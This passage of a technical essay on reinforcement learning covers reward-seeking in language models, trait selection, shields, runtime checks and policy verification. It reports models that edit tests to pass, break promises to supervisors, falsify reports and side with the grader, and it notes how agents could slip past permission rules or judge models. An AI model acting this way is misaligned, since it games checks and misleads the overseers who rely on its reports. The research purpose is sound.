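In simulations of this model, adding more environments could offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. The result assumes that reward-seeking starts with an average advantage in skill and transfers at least as well as the local skills. It also assumes that getting better at a task does not help with reward-seeking on the same task, which the essay calls unrealistic. Arithmetic also transfers between tasks, so training in more environments favours both reward-seeking and general strategies that developers want.

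Language models weaken Turner's argument in a further way. In 2022 Turner asked why an agent early in training would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. This is a good question about a network that starts from random parameters, but a language model has already learned from human text what tests, grades and rewards are. It may therefore reason about them from the start of reinforcement learning, and an update can then strengthen that reasoning. Turner conceded in 2025 that the original argument had missed this and that training on human feedback may well reinforce such thoughts, which makes the dispute an empirical one.

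### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking in OpenAI's language models. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated system that scores the model's outputs during reinforcement learning. As long as it rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves identically to one that follows the developers. The researchers therefore changed what the model had learned about its grader and observed whether its behaviour changed too.

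To instil a belief, they fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one version, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model learned from documents with the preferences reversed. The score is the difference between the two copies:

(rate of comprehensions if the grader prefers them and users prefer loops) − (rate if the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions).

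A positive score means the model sides with the grader. Earlier tests with documents about only one party had failed, because models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing. The documents described preferences but never showed a model acting on them, so that the model could not copy the behaviour.

The researchers first checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other evaluations, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users, perhaps because the original model already did.

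They then studied four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. For each snapshot, they made 36 fine-tuned versions, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose from the early to the late snapshots, while choices between the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but the results were mixed on the other two.

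A further experiment set honesty against task completion. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The model broke its promise in the following share of runs:

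| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot already broke its promise about 87% of the time before this fine-tuning. The large change therefore came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty, even though the leaders in those documents preferred completion. Results were similar on a second task, in which the model could falsify a report.

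The method also detected the effect of training that rewards cheating. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. After this training, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the average shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

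This is good evidence against applying Turner's original prediction to language models without testing it, but weaker evidence that training approaches the reward optimum. A policy that always did what it believed the grader rewarded would break the promise in 100% of runs in one condition and 0% in the other, and the late snapshot is closer to this pattern than the early one. But the beliefs were false, so acting on them in the experiment did not mean earning more of the reward o3 received in training. The experiment measured whose preferences the model followed, not how far its return was from the maximum. A reward-seeking model can still be far from optimal if it misjudges its grader or lacks the skill to satisfy it.

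The trend also comes from one training run. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that the method took many rounds of adjustment to become reliable, so a null result on a new model could be due to a poor setup. It may equally mean that the growth of reward-seeking depends on the model and the training tasks.

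### Which traits spread during training

A more general approach is to ask which features of a model's behaviour become more common during training, without assuming that any of them is a goal. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) argue that how common a pattern of reasoning ends up depends on how likely it was to begin with and on the extent to which the behaviour it leads to causes the pattern to be selected.

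Population genetics has a formula for this kind of change, the Price equation. Let r be the reward of an output and s a trait score, equal to 1 if the output has the trait and 0 otherwise. Suppose an update changes each output's probability in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the average. The trait's frequency then changes by

Δ(average of s) = η · Cov(s, r),

where η is the step size and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if outputs with the trait tend to earn more.

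Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and earn 1, and the others earn 0. A cheerful closing line appears in 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, and the grader ignores it. The covariance between reward and the cheerful line is 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. With η = 0.4, one update raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 60% and the share with the cheerful line from 50% to 52%. If training continues until every answer is correct, 60% of answers have the cheerful line. The covariance is then 0, so that share stops rising.

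*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reproduced this effect in a small experiment. The researchers used GRPO, one of the methods for training language models, to train a policy with a finite table of outputs. They tracked traits that had no effect on the reward but were correlated with the hidden quality that determined it. Traits became more common if the correlation was positive and rarer if it was negative. This supports Turner's point that selection for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it, but some traits are selected more strongly than others. In the example with the closing line, correctness has a covariance of 0.25 with reward, five times that of cheerfulness. Only traits that coincide with reward in every sample are selected as strongly as correctness.

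Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked it on several training pipelines. Such measurements could test the hypothesis from *Physics of RL* that more varied training favours reward-seeking. They don't measure how close a policy is to optimal, since a trait can become more common while the policy's reward remains well below the highest achievable.

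The Price equation can also be used to predict how fast reward itself rises. GRPO generates a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards. Substituting reward for the trait in the Price equation gives a rate of increase proportional to σ²/σ, which is σ. If all the answers in a group receive the same reward, σ is 0 and the group contributes nothing. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, uses the relationship between σ and the rate of increase to predict gains in reward.

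If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and each group contains eight answers, only about 0.8% of groups include a success. A model that succeeds 99% of the time gets eight successes in 92% of groups, so most groups no longer improve the model. The Beam report accordingly describes reward as levelling off at the "pass@k ceiling", the best result the model achieves in k attempts at the same prompt.

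Its developers fitted the learning constant on a single run and predicted the gains of 318 runs from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79, so the formula accounted for about 62% of the variation. The forecast was accurate enough to be useful without referring to the optimal policy. On this account, training reaches roughly the best of what the starting model already does occasionally. If no attempt ever includes the optimal behaviour, more of the same training cannot strengthen it, and performance stays below the optimum.

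### Optimised for a reward or optimal for it

Training optimises a policy for a reward when it repeatedly changes the policy in response to that reward. The resulting policy can still be far from optimal, as it was for the robot that was optimised to cross the hazard but learned to stay put. A policy can also be optimal without any training, as when a programmer writes the four moves of the coffee errand by hand.

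Even a policy that is optimal on the training tasks may not be optimal elsewhere. It only has to choose well in states that occur in training, so a model that follows its developers and a model that follows its grader can both get the maximum score. Predicting how they would behave under a different grader requires evidence about what the network learned, such as the contrast between the two sets of documents for o3.

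Theorems about optimal policies are still useful for predicting a system's behavior when there is reason to think its policy is optimal or close to it. In a small environment with known probabilities, a program can compute the optimal policy and deploy it. A planner that searches over accurately predicted rewards will tend towards the optimum within the range of its search. If a theorem's bound also covers near-optimal policies, we can measure how far a policy falls short of the optimum instead of assuming it is optimal.

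Working out the optimal policy also helps designers find mistakes in a reward. If the best way to earn the reward is to edit the tests, the designer has learned about a flaw that models may exploit long before training reaches any optimum. Redwood's models found that flaw because editing a test file takes one or two steps and earns reward immediately, so it appears in ordinary samples and training then makes it more common. Researchers would lose this easy check if they followed Turner's conclusion that they should stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise.

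Taking control of the computer that calculates the reward might earn even more, but it could require a hundred steps, with no reward until the last. Reasoning from the optimal policy predicts both behaviours with equal confidence. The selection account predicts the first but gives little reason to expect the second, unless the model can already plan such a sequence from what it learned before reinforcement learning.

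## Limits on actions that hold whatever policy is learned

Redwood's models could learn to edit the tests only because they had write access to the test files. If a designer makes an action impossible, no policy that training finds can take it. For actions that are dangerous only in some situations, a designer can place a shield between the policy and the environment to block or replace any action that could lead to a violation.

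*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the technique to reinforcement learning from runtime enforcement, in which a separate component monitors a running system and corrects any output that would break a rule.

### A shield for one stairwell

Suppose an office robot moves on ten squares, one of which is an open stairwell:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
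|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2 | dry | dry | dry | dry | dry |
| Row 1 | dry | dry | wet | wet | stairwell |

The robot moves up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. On a dry square every move works. On a wet square the robot may slide one square to the right instead. The formula is G ¬stairwell, and the designer builds the shield in three steps:

1. The designer models the part of the environment that matters for safety. The model lists where each move could lead, but not how likely each outcome is. It can leave out the mail, the battery and anything else that has no bearing on falling.
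2. A program computes the squares from which the robot can stay safe forever, even if an opponent chooses the worst possible outcome of every move. It starts a list of dangerous squares with the stairwell, then repeatedly adds any square where every move could lead to a listed one. This adds (4,1), where any move could end in the stairwell, and then (3,1), where any move could end on (4,1). It does not add (2,1), because moving up from there is safe. Seven squares remain.
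3. While the robot runs, the shield blocks every move that could leave these seven squares. These are right from (2,1), and down from (3,2), (4,2) and (5,2).

Only one of the four blocked moves leads directly into the stairwell. The other three look harmless for one step, but after any of them the robot's safety could no longer be guaranteed. Alshiekh and colleagues give a similar example with a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, several seconds before it could overflow.

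The tank's rule depends on how long ago the valve last moved, so the program runs the same computation on 602 pairs of an environment state and an automaton state. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the model (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*).

### Why the guarantee does not depend on training

The robot starts on one of the seven safe squares. Each safe square has at least one allowed move, and every allowed move leads to another safe square, whatever the environment does. The robot therefore remains on a safe square after any number of moves.

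This argument does not depend on the reward, the discount factor, the number of samples or the way training changes the policy. It therefore covers a network with random parameters on its first run, a policy stuck at a local optimum, and one whose training stopped early or kept switching between bad options. It also covers action B, whose leak of one in 100,000 could not be fully excluded by any tolerance on the return. A shield blocks B because the leak is possible in the model, however small its probability.

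The guarantee applies to the policy and the shield together. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two kinds of shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. With a post-posed shield, the agent may learn to propose unsafe actions because the replacements earn good rewards. Penalising those proposals discourages them but doesn't ensure that the final policy avoids them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

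An environment with a fixed shield is still a Markov decision process. If the agent has access to the shield's state, any algorithm that converges on such processes will converge to the best policy the shield allows. The designer can then use the reward to specify the task and the shield to enforce safety, so if training fails, the agent performs worse but remains safe.

The experiments fit this division. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car with a deep Q-network to drive around a block. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. On a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, a program computed the shield in 0.6 seconds. The shielded agent found the best route only if it could rank three actions at each step and was not penalized for actions the shield corrected. The other shielded versions were just as safe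 but settled on worse routes.

### Accepting a small risk

An absolute shield does not exist if every option carries some risk, and where one exists it can be too strict. For example, if the mail is on (3,1), the shield prevents the office robot from ever collecting it.

Suppose the robot slides from a wet square one time in ten. From (4,1), the safest move is up, which still ends in the stairwell with probability 0.1. From (3,1), moving up fails only if the robot slides twice in a row, so the lowest achievable risk is 0.01. A probabilistic shield with a threshold of 0.05 lets the robot fetch the mail but not step onto (4,1) deliberately. If the robot slides there, no move meets the threshold, so the shield allows only the safest one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) uses a relative version of this rule, which blocks an action if its risk is too far above that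 of the safest action.

Könighofer and colleagues tested such shields on a simulated drone that had a 5% chance of being blown off course by wind on each move. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and used thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. The two that allowed some risk led to faster learning and higher rewards than no shield or the threshold of 0, which forced the drone to take a long detour.

However, a threshold on each action does not limit the total risk. If the robot has a 1% chance of falling on each trip to the mail, it has a 63% chance of falling at least once in 100 trips. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that these shields ignore past risk to keep the computation manageable. Könighofer and colleagues accept this because a shield that counted past risks would forbid actions over dangers the agent had already survived.

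Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, measured the consequences. One of their tasks was power management, with an agent that pursued reward and disregarded safety. With a limit of 5% on the total risk, they found:

| Shield | Probability of a violation | Share of the agent's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 100% |
| Absolute | 0% | 77.1% |
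| Threshold on each action | 47.9% | 100% |
| Heck and colleagues' shield with memory | 5.0% | 84.8% |

The threshold on each action had no effect here. On a drone task with the same limit, it kept the risk at 0.1% but allowed slightly fewer choices than the shield with memory. Heck and colleagues build their shield from logged choices, adding a choice only if even the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit.

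They also prove that a shield with a non-zero risk limit cannot always be both safe and minimally restrictive. Suppose a lift takes the robot to one of two floors with equal probability, each floor has a stairwell, and the risk limit is 0.5. A policy that drives into the stairwell on only one of the floors falls with probability 0.5, which is acceptable, but a policy that does so on both floors always falls. The shield observes only the floor where the robot arrives. If it allows the fall on both floors, it is unsafe, and if it blocks the fall on either floor, it interferes with an acceptable policy.

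*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving the policy a starting risk budget and requiring it to output in advance how it divides the budget among the possible outcomes of each action. In the lift, it can assign 1 to the first floor and 0 to the second, or the reverse, because both average 0.5. Under mild conditions, the paper's shield is safe and permits every safe policy in the model.

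With a budget of 0.05, the office robot has to set aside 0.1 for the case where it slides to (4,1). If it doesn't slide, its budget after the trip is

(0.05 − 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.9 ≈ 0.044.

Repeating this calculation gives six trips before the budget falls below the 0.01 that another trip requires. If the robot slides and survives, its budget is 0 and it can make no more trips. Its total risk is then 4.7%.

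These calculations need the transition probabilities, which the designer usually has to estimate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute an interval for each probability, with 95% confidence that every interval contains the true value, and plan for the worst values inside them. In their experiments with small to moderate samples, shields that treated the observed frequencies as exact often missed the required level of safety, while the interval-based shields met it. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so for small risks the proof is better evidence than the experiments.

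As with PAC learning, the designer must also know either which transitions are possible or the smallest transition probability. In one slippery version of Pacman, small samples left the intervals too wide to build any shield that met the target.

### Projecting continuous actions

If actions are numbers such as speeds or forces, a common approach is to project an unsafe action onto the nearest safe one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write this as an optimisation problem. For a proposed action u in state x, the filter executes the action ũ that minimises

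½‖ũ − u‖², subject to s(x, ũ) ≤ 0,

where the condition on s describes the safe actions. These must be actions after which the system can still be kept safe in every later step, as with the seven squares.

Suppose a robot sets its speed for the next second and must not cross a line 0.4 metres ahead. A safety mechanism leaves a proposed speed of 0.3 metres per second unchanged but reduces 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.4. Markgraf and colleagues call this "action aliasing". If the best speed is 0.2, a policy that proposes 0.9 gets no training signal to slow down, because small changes to its proposal don't change the robot's speed. The safety mechanism therefore creates another plateau. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that aliasing can stop learning altogether. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores a slope towards the safe actions.

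Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared projection with replacement, which swaps unsafe actions for random safe ones, and masking, which restricts the agent's choice in advance. They trained agents to stabilise a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. All three methods prevented every violation, while the unprotected agents still committed some after training had converged. Replacement earned the highest reward on average. When corrected actions were penalised, both replacement and projection outperformed the average unprotected agent.

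### When the model, the sensors or the rule is wrong

All of these proofs are about a model of the environment. If water has spread to (2,1) and the model still marks it as dry, the robot can slide from there to (3,1) and on towards the stairwell. Alshiekh and colleagues make this limit explicit in their construction, where the game counts as won once the environment does something the model rules out, and the shield no longer restricts the agent.

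The designer can guard against this by listing more outcomes as possible. Krasowski and colleagues require a conformant model, one that covers everything the real system can do. But allowing for more outcomes shrinks the safe region. If every square might be wet, all of row 1 becomes dangerous, and no absolute shield exists for a robot that starts there.

A model is easy to get in a simulation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates one from a grid world with a single command. For a real building, somebody has to write the model and check it against the building. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

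Some recent methods learn part of the safety mechanism instead. *ProSh* (2025) learns an estimate of future risk. Its guarantee depends on the estimate's accuracy, and its theory covers only deterministic environments. *FAITH* (2026) trains a neural network to correct actions in high-dimensional systems, and its filter is valid only up to learning errors. Such methods can be applied to systems that nobody can model by hand, but their safety again depends on a training run. As with learned rewards, a low average error is not enough to guarantee safety.

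The shield also needs the system's current state as input. In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiment with the Atari game Seaquest, the agent received only images, while the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A robot in a building has no such source. If its sensors cannot distinguish (2,1) from (3,2), the shield has to block both right and down, and with more uncertainty it may have to block every action.

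*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) observed this outcome with a simulated aeroplane that used a camera to taxi. The shield restricted the plane's actions according to statistically calibrated estimates of its position. It could improve safety, but the plane sometimes reached states in which the shield allowed no action. A shield can also use the whole history of actions and observations, as in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), but this makes the computation much harder. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* cites a proof that the worst-case computation time grows exponentially with the size of the model for one basic class of problems, in which the agent must, with certainty, reach a goal and avoid bad states.

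Finally, someone has to write the rules that limit an agent's actions. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games and found that the best available agents violated most of them. Nobody could have identified these violations from the agents' high scores without first defining what counted as a violation. A shield that used the emulator to look a limited number of steps ahead made the agents safer, but any harm that the 42 properties omit remains possible.

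### Why "never" is easier to enforce than "eventually"

Every violation of a safety formula happens at a definite step, so there is a last moment at which a shield can prevent it. With F office, which requires the robot to reach the office eventually, there is no step at which the shield must intervene, because a robot that has wandered for a million steps may still go there.

A shield can keep success possible, for example by stopping the robot from draining its battery far from a charger. Könighofer and colleagues note that an agent that keeps trying every allowed action at random will then eventually reach the goal. A robot that doesn't explore this way can circle in row 2 forever, satisfying G ¬stairwell on every run but delivering nothing, like the robot that learned to stay put.

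Adding a deadline turns "eventually" into a safety formula. If the robot must reach an office ten moves away within 100 steps and its moves always work, a shield can leave it alone until the remaining steps are just enough to get there from its current square, then force it along the shortest route. The designer needs a model that includes that route, and the shield completes the task itself whenever the policy fails to. If a wheel might slip on every move, no absolute shield can guarantee arrival.

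*Follow the STARs* (Anand, 2025) presents shields that enforce "eventually" formulas on already trained policies. A parameter controls how strongly the shield interferes, and the operator can change it while a robot is running. Raising it pushes the robot harder towards the specified goal but preserves less of the policy's own behaviour. The operator still has to decide how long to wait before overruling the policy.

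### Permissions and rule checks for language-model agents

A language-model agent that uses a computer acts through commands, file operations and messages, which a program can intercept before they take effect. Permission limits are the simplest case. If the operating system refuses all writes to the test files, a coding agent cannot pass the tests by editing them, regardless of what its training rewarded. This guarantee requires a correct access-control system but no model of the agent's reasoning. The agent can still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, because the rule only blocks writes to the test files.

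A runtime check can also enforce rules that depend on history. A two-state automaton is enough to enforce "send no external email after reading a confidential file". Opening a confidential file moves the automaton to its second state, where the check blocks every external email.

The hard part is modelling what else the agent's actions can do. An agent might copy the text into a folder that another program uploads, or start a script that sends the email the next day. If the check covers only the agent's own commands, it has to block the script before it starts, just as the office shield blocks the step onto wet floor. But no program can determine what every script will do. The designer can forbid all unreviewed scripts, which is safe but rules out much useful work, or run them in an isolated environment with no network access.

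Other rules have no formal model. Nobody has a labelling function for "the agent misled a customer", so a developer who wants to enforce a rule against this at run time might have a second language model judge each message. That judge is a learned classifier, so its errors limit the protection. If it misses 1% of misleading messages and the agent attempts 500 of them, about five get through. If those five earn more reward than honest messages, further training makes the agent send more messages of the kind the judge misses.

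## Checking the policy that training produced

A shield limits what a policy can do without examining the policy. The alternative is to let training produce a policy by any means, then check it before anyone relies on it. Training then counts as an untrusted search. It may stop early, get stuck or follow a badly chosen reward, but a valid check of the result still holds. Similarly, anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them, however they were found.

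Such checks fill a gap that Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) describe in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*. Except possibly in finite environments, the reward schemes for LTL guarantee nothing about a trained policy that is not optimal.

### Fixing the policy leaves a Markov chain

A Markov decision process leaves the choice of action open. Fixing the policy gives each state a single probability distribution over next states. The result is a Markov chain, and a program can compute the probability that the chain satisfies a specification.

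Suppose a robot starts in a hall and has to reach the office without falling into a stairwell. The chain has three states: hall, office and stairwell. In the hall, the robot can choose between two routes:

| Action in the hall | Reaches the office | Falls into the stairwell | Stays in the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short way | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Long way | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Suppose training has produced a policy that takes the short way with probability 0.25 and the long way with probability 0.75. Averaging the two rows with these weights gives the chain: from the hall, the robot reaches the office with probability 0.275, falls with probability 0.025 and stays with probability 0.7. If it stays, its chance of success is the same as before. The probability of success, x, therefore satisfies

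x = 0.275 + 0.7x,

which gives x = 0.275/0.3, or about 0.917. The optimal policy always takes the long way and succeeds with probability 1. A theorem about optimal policies concerns that policy, while this calculation gives the probability for the policy the designer actually has.

A larger chain has one equation of this kind for each state. The program first follows the possible transitions to find every state from which success is impossible, and sets x to 0 in those states. The equations then have only one solution, which rules out the false solutions that the Bellman equations allowed when the discount factor was 1. For a general LTL formula, the program builds the chain from the product process and computes the probability that a run ends up in a set of states where it satisfies the formula.

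This calculation detects failures that a tolerance on the return cannot rule out, however small the tolerance. For the robot that took the leaking action B one time in a thousand, it correctly gives 0 as the probability of staying inside forever.

### What model checkers have found

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, applied this method to neural-network policies trained with PPO. Their program starts at the initial state, queries the network for its action probabilities, adds every state that those actions can lead to, and repeats this until no new states appear. Storm, a program for analysing probabilistic models, then solves the equations. The number of layers and neurons does not limit the method, because the program only needs the network's outputs. The cost depends mainly on how many states and transitions the policy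 can reach:

| Task | Property | States | Probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Crosses the road | 496 | 0.70 | 11 seconds |
| Avoidance | Collides within 100 steps | 15,625 | 0.84 | 22 minutes |
| Crazy Climber | Ever collides | 40,960 | 1.00 | 22 minutes |

Building the chains took nearly all of this time. In Freeway, the same tool computed that the maximum probability of crossing under any policy is 1, so the trained policy was well short of optimal.

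The check has to use the policy exactly as it will run. A method that needs less computation assumes that the policy always takes its most probable action. For Crazy Climber, this assumption gives a collision probability of 0, but the trained policy sometimes takes less probable actions and eventually collides with probability 1. The robot in the hall shows the same effect on a smaller scale, since its most probable action is the long way, which never leads to a fall.

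The policy being checked does not have to come from reinforcement learning. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write the weights of small policy networks directly as numbers. On three tasks, all 18 networks reached the optimal probability, which Gross confirmed with the model checker Storm.

A further task required a simulated taxi to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then edited the weights to correct the wrong choices, which raised the share to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0, because the taxi's route still passed through at least one state where the network chose wrongly. After one more edit,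 based on Storm's result, the probability was 1 again. A high rate of correct decisions is therefore a poor substitute for checking the whole chain.

### Certificates for continuous systems

If a system's state consists of positions and speeds, there are infinitely many states, and a program cannot solve a separate equation for each. A certificate is a function whose properties prove that the system meets its specification, so the equations don't have to be solved. The designer has to find such a function and verify that it has those properties in every state.

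Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, verify that a policy reaches a target without entering an unsafe region, with probability at least ρ. Their certificate is a function V that assigns a non-negative number to each state and meets three conditions:

1. In every starting state, V is at most 1.
2. In every unsafe state, V is at least 1/(1 − ρ).
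3. In every state outside the target where V is below 1/(1 − ρ), the expected value of V after the next step is lower than its current value by at least some fixed ε > 0.

V is a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average. If ρ = 0.99, V is at most 1 at the start of a run and must reach 100 before the run can enter the unsafe region. If more than 1% of runs reached 100, they alone would bring the average of V above 1, which is impossible because the average starts at or below 1 and never rises. So at most 1% of runs become unsafe. The others must eventually reach the target, because otherwise V would keep falling by ε on average and drop below 0, which it cannot do.

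For the robot in the hall, let V be 0 in the office, 1 in the hall and 10 in the stairwell. The expected value after a step from the hall is

0.275 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.025 × 10 = 0.95.

This is below 1, so V proves that the success probability is at least 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. Any number below 12 would also work for the stairwell. As that number approaches 12, the proven bound approaches the exact success probability, 1 − 1/12, or about 0.917.

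### How a learner and a verifier alternate

For a continuous system, V is often a neural network. Badings and colleagues find it with a loop:

1. A reinforcement learning algorithm supplies an initial policy.
2. The learner trains V to meet the three conditions at a sample of points, and also adjusts the policy.
3. The verifier divides the state space into cells and checks the conditions for each cell. If the result for a cell is inconclusive, it splits the cell into smaller ones. If it finds a point that definitely violates a condition, it passes its violations to the learner, which goes back to step 2.
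4. The loop ends when every cell passes.

The verifier checks the centre of a cell and extends the result to the whole cell using a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a function can change per unit of distance. If V falls by 0.05 on average from the centre, and the Lipschitz constant implies that the average fall differs by at most 0.04 elsewhere in the cell, then V falls by at least 0.01 on average from every point in the cell.

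If the loop ends, V is a proof for the adjusted policy, which may differ from the initial one. If it does not end, the designer cannot conclude that the policy is unsafe, because there may be a certificate that the learner failed to find.

Verifying a high probability takes a lot of computation. For ρ = 99.9999%, V has to rise from at most 1 to at least a million between the starting states and the unsafe states, so it is steep and the cells must be tiny. Badings and colleagues train a network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. In their example with ρ = 99.99%, this allows cells more than 60 times as wide in each dimension, so a system with two state variables needs at least 3,600 times fewer cells. With this change and tighter Lipschitz constants, they verified probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

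### Barrier functions and the cost of verification

For systems without randomness, designers often use a control barrier function B, which is negative in every unsafe state. Wherever B is 0 or more, some available control must keep B from falling too fast, and where B is exactly 0, that control must keep B from falling at all. A system that starts with B at 0 or above can then stay safe forever.

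This proves that safe controls exist, but not that a trained policy chooses them. To certify the policy, the verifier has to check the same condition for the control the policy chooses. A designer can also use B as the safety condition for a shield.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) speeds up verification by enclosing the network and the system's equations between linear bounds. The method verified six barrier networks with two or three hidden layers, taking between 2 seconds and 36 minutes on each. The slowest verification examined about three million regions. An older solver took 11 and 30 minutes on two networks that the new method verified in 2 and 6 seconds, and it ran out of time on two others.

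Adding state variables makes verification much harder. If a verifier divides each variable into 100 intervals, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give a trillion. Splitting only the inconclusive cells avoids much of this work, but verification can still be slow. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses a related certificate, which proves that a controller can steer a system to a chosen point. For a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, verification took from about a quarter of a second to more than six hours, depending on the condition and the method.

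### Using the value function as a certificate

Finding a certificate is a second difficult search, but Abate and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can supply one as a by-product. Suppose the formula is G F mail, the reward is 1 for each step on the mail square, γ is 0.9, and the policy takes the robot around the circuit of ten squares. Let V now be the policy's value in each square, and define

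W = 1/(1 − γ) − V = 10 − V.

W is about 9.41 just after the robot leaves the mail square, when the mail is nine moves away. It then falls by at least 0.066 on every move and reaches 8.46 when the robot gets back to the mail. Since W is never negative, the robot cannot go without mail forever. W may rise again after each visit.

With γ = 0.99, this reward made a risky jump more attractive than the circuit, so it is a bad reward for choosing a policy. It can still be used to check one, because the proof needs only that W falls where it should under the given policy, whether or not that policy maximises the reward. If the robot jumps and lands in the pit, V is 0 there and W stays at 10, so the check fails.

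Abate and colleagues tested two reward designs on a slippery 20-by-20 grid with eight specifications. For each specification, they used one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that does not. The certificates passed for all eight satisfying policies and failed for all the others, whose satisfaction probabilities ranged from 0.02 to 0.83. These certificates can prove only satisfaction with probability 1, so they could not show that a policy succeeds 83% of the time. The researchers also computed the exact values used in the experiments from known transition probabilities. Their theorems also cover continuous systems, but they leave experiments with neural-network value estimates to future work.

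### Counting failures

A designer who has no model of the environment can still run the policy many times and count its failures. Suppose the policy fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If n runs produce no failures, the designer can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest remaining p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

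p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A test of 3,000 runs without a failure supports a failure rate below 0.1%. To support a rate below one in a million, the designer needs three million runs without a failure. The test works for a policy network of any size, even if the designer doesn't know how the network works.

If each run takes 1,000 seconds, 3,000 runs on one physical robot take about 35 days. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the designer would then need about 4,700 runs to support the same 0.1% bound.

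The 95% refers to how often the test gives a correct bound. A policy that fails 0.1% of the time still passes a test of 3,000 runs about 5% of the time. A designer who tests 20 such policies and keeps any that pass has a 64% chance of keeping at least one. To keep the overall chance of a mistake below 5%, the designer can allow each policy a 0.25% chance of passing by luck. The bound is then about 6/n, so each policy needs 6,000 runs to show a failure rate below 0.1%. The same problem arises when a designer retrains and retests a policy until it passes.

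### Accepting only policies that test no worse

A designer who already has a working policy may need to know only whether a new one is at least as good. In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed methods for checking this using the old policy's past runs, before the new policy controls anything.

The runs have to be reweighted because the new policy would have acted differently. For each run, a program multiplies together the ratios

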